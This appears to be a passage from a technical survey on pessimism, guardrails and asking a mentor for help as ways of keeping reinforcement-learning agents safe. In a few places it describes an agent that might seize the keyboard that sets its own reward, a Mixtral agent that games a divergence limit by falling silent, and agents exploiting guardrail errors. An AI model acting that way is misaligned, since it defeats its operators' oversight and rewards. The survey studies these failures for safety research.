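where the expectation follows the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

It may seem odd that the margins elsewhere don't matter. With a single step, the reason takes one line:

true value of chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of best action ≥ true value of best action − 2Γ(best action).

The first inequality holds because every score is a lower bound, and the second because the agent picks the highest score. The third holds because the estimate may be too low by up to Γ, and the algorithm subtracts another Γ. The bound doesn't depend on the chosen action's margin, so the agent can have very little data on the 999 bad actions and still lose at most 0.046.

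If the best action is the one tried only once, its margin is 2.3 and the bound is useless, because no loss can exceed 1. More data helps only if it covers what the best policy would do. In that case, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K recorded trajectories, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. Jin and colleagues prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

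Their margin is the bonus that some exploration methods add for unfamiliar actions, with its sign reversed. They assume nothing about how widely the data range, but they assume the data come from the environment where the agent will act. A floor panel that opens only after training violates this assumption, so the bound doesn't apply.

### Penalties inside a learned model

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, apply pessimism to a learned model of the environment. They train four networks on the dataset to predict the next state and measure the largest disagreement between any two of them:

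disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖.

If the networks' predictions for a state-action pair differ by more than a threshold, the pair counts as unknown. The agent then trains inside the model, where any unknown pair sends it to a state called HALT. It can never leave HALT and receives a penalty of κ at every step. Suppose the networks predict speeds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 metres per second after the robot brakes on marble. The highest and lowest predictions differ by 0.7, so the pair is unknown if the threshold is 0.4. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, HALT has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, and the robot learns routes that avoid the marble.

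This kind of pessimism trains an agent to avoid unknown states, but not how to behave once it is in one. HALT exists only in the model, so a real robot set down on marble just follows its policy. In training, every unknown action led to the same HALT, so almost nothing favored braking on marble over accelerating.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model can't exceed its real value by more than an error term. If the model and the real environment start from the same distribution of states, this term is 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step, and α limits the model's error on known state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1%, it is 198R. Total discounted reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so the guarantee is nearly useless unless the model is extremely accurate. The proof also requires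 a detector that guarantees this accuracy on known pairs, but a detector that relies on agreement between networks can't do so, because the networks may share a mistake. In the paper's experiments, though, the value in the model never substantially exceeded the real one.

*MOPO*, published the same month, replaces the hard stop with a gradual penalty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent in a learned model with the reward

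r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut across an unfamiliar carpet gains the robot 5 points and takes three steps with u = 1. With λ = 1 the penalty is 3 and the robot takes the shortcut. With λ = 2 the penalty is 6 and it goes around. Under *MOReL*, if those steps counted as unknown, the robot would avoid the carpet even if the shortcut gained it 50 points.

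If u never understates the model's error and λ is large enough, the penalized return is a lower bound on the real one. In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This standard deviation mainly measures expected randomness, so the familiar wet tiles could incur a larger penalty than the untried marble. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), later researchers tried other ensemble-based measures in *MOPO*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between networks as the typical choice.

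Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the *MOPO* penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated trajectories when they reach an unknown region, which is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of 0. This is pessimistic only if ordinary steps earn more than 0. If a robot lost a point for every minute of unfinished work, it would learn to enter unknown regions to stop losing points.

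### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without a model of the environment. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this term to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the actions in the data).

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy favours driving down the ramp at full speed, valued at 9, and the operator always drove slowly, valued at 4, the term in brackets is 9 − 4 = 5. Training reduces this difference by lowering the value of full speed and raising the value of driving slowly.

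If the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, each update gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a | s) / π_data(a | s) − 1),

where π and π_data are the probabilities of the action under the new policy and in the data. Suppose the new policy drives fast half the time and slowly half the time, while the operator drove fast 5% of the time. The update lowers the value of driving fast by 9α and raises the value of driving slowly by about 0.5α. The policy's average value falls by about 4.3α. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, this average is very likely to be a lower bound on the policy's true value at every state in the data, though the values of single actions can still be too high.

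The penalty applies to unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Training never evaluates Q in a state outside the dataset, so it doesn't directly lower the value of a room the robot has never entered. The proof assumes that the data include every action in each state, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. In practice the penalty also lowers the values of actions missing from the data, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

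### Benchmark results

The early comparisons used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets that includes recordings of three simulated robots learning to run or hop. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The table averages scores that Kidambi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues published in 2020, so it does not reflect how current methods rank. The unpenalized method is soft actor-critic, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, applied to the fixed data.

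| Source of the data | Imitation | No penalty | MOPO | Conservative Q-learning | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 5 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 39 |
| Partly trained policy | 24 | −1 | 29 | 69 | 72 |
| Everything a policy did while training | 21 | 1 | 53 | 42 | 61 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 51 | 1 | 44 | 91 | 86 |

Pessimism made a large difference here, but a penalty did not always help. On the hopping robot's data from a partly trained policy and an expert, *MOPO* scored 24, compared with 56 for the same model-based method without the penalty and 112 for imitating the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) similarly notes that *MOPO* often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

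The results depended on the training data as much as the theory predicts. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, *MOReL* earned an average reward of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of random data.

A pessimistic agent can still go beyond its data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the cheetah also had to jump. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809 under the new reward, while *MOPO* earned 4,017. Without the penalty, the same method earned 2,971.

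These scores are average rewards in the simulator that produced the data, so they aren't evidence that an agent avoids catastrophes. A robot that scores 100 in 999 episodes and 0 in the one where it falls down a staircase averages 99.9. The tests also don't include hazards that appear only after training. Buckman and colleagues distinguish their guarantees about expected reward from research on safety guarantees. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in situations it has not encountered.

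### Where pessimism stops helping

Pessimism affects an agent's choices only if it varies between options. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large number from every estimate leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The penalty has to be larger where the agent knows less, which requires a good way to measure how much it knows.

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues believed no such uncertainty measure was available for neural networks, and they considered ensembles theoretically unjustified. Many methods instead penalize a policy for differing from the one that collected the data, which amounts to assuming maximum uncertainty about every departure from recorded behaviour. The penalty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. Engineers could weaken the penalty by hand, but finding the right strength usually means trying policies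 in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

Buckman and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on four simplified Atari games. The pessimistic agent generally did well with both narrow and varied data. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while an agent without pessimism did almost perfectly when the data were moderately varied. With enough variety, the data can correct most overestimates, and the penalty then only worsens the agent's performance.

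### Penalizing only some unfamiliar actions

A common objection to these methods is that a uniform penalty also suppresses useful generalization. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated robots as the ratio of random to expert data rose. Conservative Q-learning raises the values of the actions in the data, including the random ones.

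Newer methods are meant to separate promising unfamiliar actions from dangerous ones. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes DOSER, which uses two diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. One models the actions taken in each state and the other models the states. To score an action, DOSER adds noise to it, removes the noise with the action model and measures the reconstruction error. The action counts as unfamiliar if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the training errors.

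DOSER then predicts where an unfamiliar action would lead. It treats the action as beneficial if the predicted next state is familiar and is valued at least as highly as the state the best familiar action would lead to. Beneficial actions get a bonus based on the difference between the two states' values. Training pushes the values of other unfamiliar actions towards the lowest possible total reward. For example, if the operator always drove around a rug, DOSER could favour driving straight across it to a familiar spot on the other side.

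Wang and colleagues tested DOSER on nine D4RL datasets, excluding those from untrained policies. It averaged 93.2, compared with 77.6 for conservative Q-learning and 93.0 for A2PR, a method from 2024. The same detector with a uniform penalty averaged 91.6, so penalizing selectively added only 1.6 points, and most of the improvement over conservative Q-learning came from other parts of the method. The largest gain from selective penalties was 4.2 points, on a dataset of everything a simulated cheetah did during training. The objection to uniform penalties seems right, but on these tasks they lowered scores only slightly.

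Penalizing only some unfamiliar actions may also remove caution where it matters most. DOSER classifies an unfamiliar action with a dynamics model that has no data on that action, and Wang and colleagues list this reliance on the model as a limitation. Suppose the rug covers an open floor panel. The model has data only on motion over solid floor, so it may predict that the robot will arrive safely on the other side. That spot is familiar and has a high value, so DOSER would reward the robot for driving across the rug, while a uniform penalty would discourage it.

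## Can pessimism keep an agent from causing an unprecedented event?

In theory, pessimism can keep an agent from causing an unprecedented event with high probability, even if the designers don't specify the event. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove this for an idealised agent that plans for the worst outcome it considers plausible and sometimes lets a mentor act for it. The proof requires the agent to give some weight to a correct model of its world from the start, and the agent needs far more computation than any real machine has. Unlike the offline agents in the previous section, this agent learns while it acts. It runs forever without resets, so a mistake may be permanent.

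### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models. Each model ν predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history and the next action. Each also has a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After each step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of models that predicted well and lower the others.

To plan, the agent takes models from the top of the list, heaviest first, until they hold more than a share β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy

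π^β = the π that maximizes [min over ν in the top models of V(π, ν)],

where V(π, ν) is the discounted future reward that model ν predicts for policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the cleaning robot reaches a rug it has never crossed. Two models fit everything it has observed. In one, the floor under the rug is solid. In the other, the rug covers an open floor panel, and a robot that falls in never earns a reward again. The robot gives the first model a weight of 97% and the second 3%.

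| Plan | Value if the floor is solid | Value if the panel is open | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug | 0.90 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Go round | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An agent that maximizes the weighted average crosses the rug. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95, because the first model alone holds more than 95% of the weight. With β = 0.99, the agent has to consider both models, and it goes around the rug. Experience elsewhere won't change its choice, because the two models make identical predictions until someone crosses the rug.

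The mentor can settle the question. The agent also keeps a weighted list of models of the mentor. At each step it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world. The agent asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

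Suppose the robot assigns a 50% chance to the mentor crossing the rug, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. The robot asks only if it draws a solid floor, a mentor who crosses, and a margin below 0.1. The probability of drawing all three is 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 2.4%. If the mentor crosses safely, the robot can discard the second model and cross by itself next time.

The paper's first author, michaelcohen (2020), wrote a forum post with the same title. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah noted that such approaches typically use a separate model to detect anomalies. The paper's agent instead defers based on its own uncertainty.

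### Two guarantees

Both guarantees assume that the true environment μ is among the world models. The first also assumes that the mentor's real policy π^m is among the mentor models. It concerns performance. With probability 1,

lim inf as t → ∞ of [V(π^β, μ) − V(π^m, μ)] ≥ 0,

where both values start from the agent's history at time t. In the long run, then, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it asks for help approaches 0. Roughly, if the mentor could do noticeably better, the agent would keep asking, learn what the mentor's choices lead to, and then plan them itself.

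This guarantee has no deadline, and it doesn't rule out permanent damage. If the robot breaks a wheel, the mentor would also do badly controlling it afterward, so the robot can still match the mentor's performance.

The second guarantee concerns safety. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, within a limit on time and memory slightly stricter than the limit on the world models. Then

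P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the true model's starting weight and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The bound covers the agent's whole life and approaches 1 as β does. The mentor may still cause E.

### A model in which the new event is ruinous

To prove the second guarantee, Cohen and Hutter construct a model μ_E that copies the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. This model needs only the true model's program plus a check for E, so it is also on the agent's list. The constant c_E is μ_E's starting weight divided by the true model's.

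Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. The true model's weight can fall by chance, but it is unlikely to fall far. For example, the probability that it ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten.

If μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, the other models have a combined weight below β, so the agent must include μ_E among the models it plans with. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will instead choose a plan with a positive worst-case value, or ask the mentor if no such plan exists. In the rug example, the open-panel model serves as μ_E.

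Cohen and Hutter apply the same reasoning informally to an agent that might seize control of its own reward, which an operator enters at a keyboard. The agent could model the reward as whatever number someone types or as how satisfied the operators are. These models agree as long as the operators type honest scores, but seizing the keyboard would be worth a lot under the first and little under the second. A pessimistic agent that considers both has no reason to seize it. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

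### How strong is the guarantee?

The required β can be extremely close to 1. If the true model starts with a weight of 10% and c_E is 0.001, keeping the chance of causing E below 1% takes a β of at least 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter answer that the mentor could act alone for a long time first, so that the true model gains most of the weight. That would raise w(μ) but not c_E, because μ_E fits the mentor's data equally well, so the required β would still be about 0.99999. Events that take a longer program to recognise tend to have a smaller c_E, so no single β protects against all of them. If the true environment isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer holds, as is also the case for a KWIK learner.

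Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple models. Their algorithm examines every possible future up to some horizon. With four actions, ten observations and five reward levels, each step has 200 possible outcomes. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.1, the algorithm looks 22 steps ahead, so it must evaluate more than 10^50 futures under each model. They hope that approximations will keep the agent's useful properties.

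Whether an event is unprecedented also depends on its description. A robot that has crossed a corridor a hundred times may never have crossed it on a leap day. The theorem covers every description within the computational limit, so the designers don't have to choose one, but the starting weights determine which novelties the agent guards against. Some novelties are unavoidable, such as the first moment of a new year. If the set includes a model that predicts ruin at that moment, every action has a worst-case value of 0, so the robot hands control to the mentor. Once it earns a reward in the new year, it can discard that model. Cohen and Hutter prove that moments when every plan has a worst-case value of 0 occur only finitely often if real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

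The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so after one fire it no longer applies to fires. It also applies to good events, so a robot that works out a much better way to clean windows may never try it unless the mentor does first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can still outperform a mentor who overlooks patterns. They expect an agent with β = 0.99 to exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, though this argument is informal.

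They do prove it for one toy case. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

This example also shows a gap in the safety guarantee. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. E is certain to happen eventually, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to make the choice that triggers it. So the mentor usually triggers it, with an ordinary toss of a fair coin. Similarly, a robot could gradually nudge a bucket to the edge of a shelf and then ask for help, and the mentor could knock the bucket off with a routine turn. Designers therefore have to trust the mentor even in situations that the mentor alone would never have created.

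### An advisor who avoids traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) makes stronger assumptions and derives explicit limits on both losses and requests for help. She starts with an example of a trap. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be guaranteed to do well in both, because the first action it tries may trap it permanently. Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent starts over after each episode.

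Kosoy's agent can instead delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long term. The agent considers N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out, and otherwise it delegates. The robot would cross the rug itself only if the advisor might cross it under all of those hypotheses.

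Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy from the beginning, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full. If the agent plans over a horizon 16 times longer, the bound on its average loss per step halves and the bound on the number of delegations doubles. But the bound on loss grows with N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Ignoring other factors, it becomes meaningful only when the horizon reaches about a million steps for ten hypotheses, or about 10^18 steps for 1,000. The analysis also requires a finite number of states and actions.

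### Limiting the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to a guardrail that checks another agent's actions. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the guardrail needs information about what counts as harm, but it can allow a new action if no plausible theory predicts much harm from it.

The guardrail ranks theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

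true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

As before, the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall below δ times its starting value, so the guardrail keeps that theory.

Suppose four theories have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and put the probability of harm from crossing the rug at 1%, 2%, 40% and 90%. The average prediction is about 6%. With α = 5%, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and uses 40% as its estimate. If the limit is 10%, this guardrail blocks the action, while one based on the average would allow it.

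Bengio and colleagues tested this on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, and an explosion ends the episode if the reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused explosions but got little reward, while with α near 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were common. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee in this game would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, a very cautious setting.

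A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a high total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%. Even a guardrail given the true reward rule allowed many deaths with a 10% limit.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest a mentor could help by demonstrating such actions. Another problem is that the agent might learn to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

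### When staying close to an imitation fails

Developers often train a language model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, while limiting how far the model moves from its original predictions. They usually measure this change with the KL divergence, which averages log(p_agent / p_base) over the agent's actions. If the agent always takes an action that the original model gives a probability of 1/1,024, the divergence is 10 bits. Actions that people would almost never take should therefore produce a large divergence.

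*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail in new situations if the original model is a Bayesian imitator, which averages over hypotheses about how people behave. For every such hypothesis, a slightly more complex one makes the same predictions until a new event E, so both fit all the data so far. After E, the more complex one predicts that people will do whatever earns the agent a high reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent is safe because it treats models of this kind as a reason for caution, but here the agent can use them to justify the high-reward behavior.

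Suppose these hypotheses have a combined weight of one in a million when E happens. The agent can act as if they were true at a one-time cost of about 20 bits, because the imitator then adapts to what it observes and expects the same behaviour to continue. In general, the agent can get a predicted value above any target v below the best possible one, at a cost in bits of at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ),

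where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history, and d is a small constant. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data makes the simplest remaining new event more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

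They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model, which played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit of 20 nats (about 29 bits) per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which made the student say nothing too. Switching to silence used much of the 20 nats, but staying silent used little more. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

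Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 picked the original model's transcripts over those of the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons, and over those of the 20-nat agents in 89%. The experiment shows that an agent can switch to simple behaviour that people wouldn't choose while diverging only slightly from the original model. It doesn't test the theory directly, because Mixtral isn't a true Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward.

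Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in 2022. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it. Suppose three models give crossing the rug probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and going round 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The imitator then crosses with probability 0, goes round with probability 0.5, and asks for help the remaining half of the time. Crossing would have an infinite KL penalty, which no reward could outweigh.

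If the true model of the mentor is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. An agent that stays within some distance of the imitator therefore stays within the same distance of the mentor. This reduces performance somewhat, since a limit that prevents radically inhuman behaviour may also exclude superhuman solutions.

Nobody had found a practical way to compute such an imitator when Cohen and colleagues wrote. They suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

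## Can an agent stay safe by asking for help, and how often must it ask?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can be almost as safe as its mentor if the mentor follows a learnable rule and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. It also proves that if the rule is too complicated to learn, an agent that rarely asks may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper shows that the number of questions can grow very quickly with the number of features that describe a situation.

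### Surviving every round

In their model, an agent works for T rounds. In each round it observes an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The probability of getting through all the rounds is therefore the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

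where μ_t is the payoff in round t. A good average isn't enough. If 999 payoffs are 1 and one is 0, the average is 0.999, but a catastrophe is certain. If all 1,000 payoffs are 0.999, the agent survives with a probability of only 37%.

Regret here means the mentor's product minus the agent's product on the same inputs. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as T grows.

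The agent never observes the payoffs. A robot that crosses a wet floor without falling doesn't find out how likely a fall was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it has no weighted list of world models to reason with. Instead, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

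Suppose x is the angle of a ramp in degrees and L is 0.01. If the robot treats a 12° ramp as the mentor would treat a 10° one, its chance of survival is within 2 percentage points of what it would be if it followed the mentor's advice for 12°. The assumption fails if the wheels suddenly lose their grip at 11°, unless the description of the ramp also includes grip.

### Why rare questions can be fatal

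Local generalization alone doesn't make the agent safe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues construct a problem in which the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. They divide the range into many equal sections, and the correct action for each section could be set by a coin toss.

The correct action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of a section, but it falls to 1 − L/(2 × number of sections) in the middle, which is as low as local generalization allows. Because the two payoffs are equal at the edges, the correct action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

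Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in at least 9,000. It will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or one in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

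The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent that was wrong in every round would still have about a 78% chance of surviving. But if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approaches 0 as T grows, some number of sections in between makes its chance of survival approach 0 too. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

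The theorem describes the worst case, and few real mentors would switch between two actions thousands of times, without any pattern, as a ramp gets steeper.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

To rule out such mentors, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. They use two measures of complexity, the VC dimension (introduced earlier) and the Littlestone dimension. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner if the learner sees the correct answer after each guess.

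Rules of the form "drive down any ramp below a certain angle" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can always choose an angle the learner is still unsure about. The algorithm works if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if only the VC dimension is finite and the adversary can't choose inputs too precisely. For example, the adversary might be unable to make any range of angles occur more than ten times as often as it would if all angles were equally likely.

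The agent keeps a weighted list of policies that approximates the class. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. It picks a policy, usually at random with heavier ones more likely, and checks which action the policy proposes.
3. It searches its stored answers for a similar input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none, it asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores it. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

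In step 3, the stored answer has to match the proposed action. Suppose the mentor has often told the robot to stop near the top of a staircase. If the chosen policy proposes to keep driving, those answers don't make that action familiar, so the robot asks the mentor.

The first two steps keep the number of mistakes low, and the third limits the harm from each one. Let n be the number of features and ε a number that the designers choose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about Tε mistakes, and each adds at most ε^(1/n) to the risk of catastrophe. The regret is therefore about T × ε^(1 + 1/n). The number of questions is about

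√(T/ε) + Tε + 1/ε.

The first term comes from the random questions in step 1, and the last is roughly the number of answers needed to cover the space of inputs. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)), so the regret is T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the agent asks T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. The table applies these formulas to a million rounds.

| Features | Distance that counts as similar | Mistakes | Regret | Rounds with a question |
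|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 72% |

These numbers show how the bounds scale, not how often a real system would ask or fail. With ten features, the share of rounds in which the agent asks would fall to 10% only after 10^42 rounds. The space of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the agent needs far more answers to cover it, even with a looser definition of "similar".

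The total risk falls as T grows, even though a longer run has more chances to go wrong, because the agent knows T in advance. For a longer run, it uses a stricter definition of "similar" and asks more questions in total.

The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because its list may contain up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension. In the table's first row, this limit is 410,000 policies if d is 1 and about 10^56 if d is 10.

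### Environments without resets

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalise an agent for ending up in a worse state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the total rewards of an agent and a mentor that start in the same state and then act separately. Nobody resets the agent, and there can be infinitely many states. If the robot locks itself in a cupboard on its first day, its regret includes all the reward the mentor would have earned outside.

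The new algorithm again asks the mentor for help both at random times and in unfamiliar states. The main addition is a proof that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the probability of moving to particular states. The guarantee then implies that the agent visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor, and so earns similar rewards.

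The lost reward and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. With one feature, over a million steps, the agent would lose about 3% of the maximum reward per step and ask for help in about 3% of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features, both figures would be about 53%.

The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. That class must meet the same complexity limits as before. Local generalization must now also hold for transitions between states, so following the mentor's advice for a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as following its advice for the current one.

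The agent must also measure the distance between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect OOD detector. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce how often the agent must ask for help.

### Agents that ask too late

The theory assumes the agent asks before it makes a mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it.

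One experiment let an agent ask for help when its action probabilities looked uncertain, and tested five measures of that uncertainty. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, acted as the mentor and chose the action whenever the first one asked. Across 1,000 test levels, asking improved the results. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

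Using an anomaly detector on the game's images or the agent's internal features to decide when to ask for help worked somewhat better than using the action probabilities. Asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector, probably because some of the requests came early enough to help.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The one using the game's images asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one using the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. If so, a detector that relies on those features can't detect that the coin has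 moved.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) designed PAINT, an agent that asks for help after something has gone wrong. It learns tasks like inserting a peg into a hole, and if it drops the peg off the table, a person has to put it back. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent can still recover by itself, and the agent asks for a reset when that probability falls below 50%.

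The person also provides the classifier's training data. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck, so the person only has to find the first step at which recovery became impossible. A binary search through 100,000 steps takes about 17 judgements. The agent needed 80 resets to learn one simulated task and 124 to learn another, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. PAINT reduces the need for supervision when damage is easy to repair, but it relies on resets, and a person can't undo damage such as a burnt building. The classifier may also miss a kind of failure that first appears late in training.

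### Asking when several options remain

Robots can also ask because an instruction is ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, in which a language model lists four possible next actions, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns each a probability. The robot discards options below a threshold and asks a person to choose if more than one is left. Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model assigns them 50% and 40% and the threshold is 20%, the robot asks which bowl to use.

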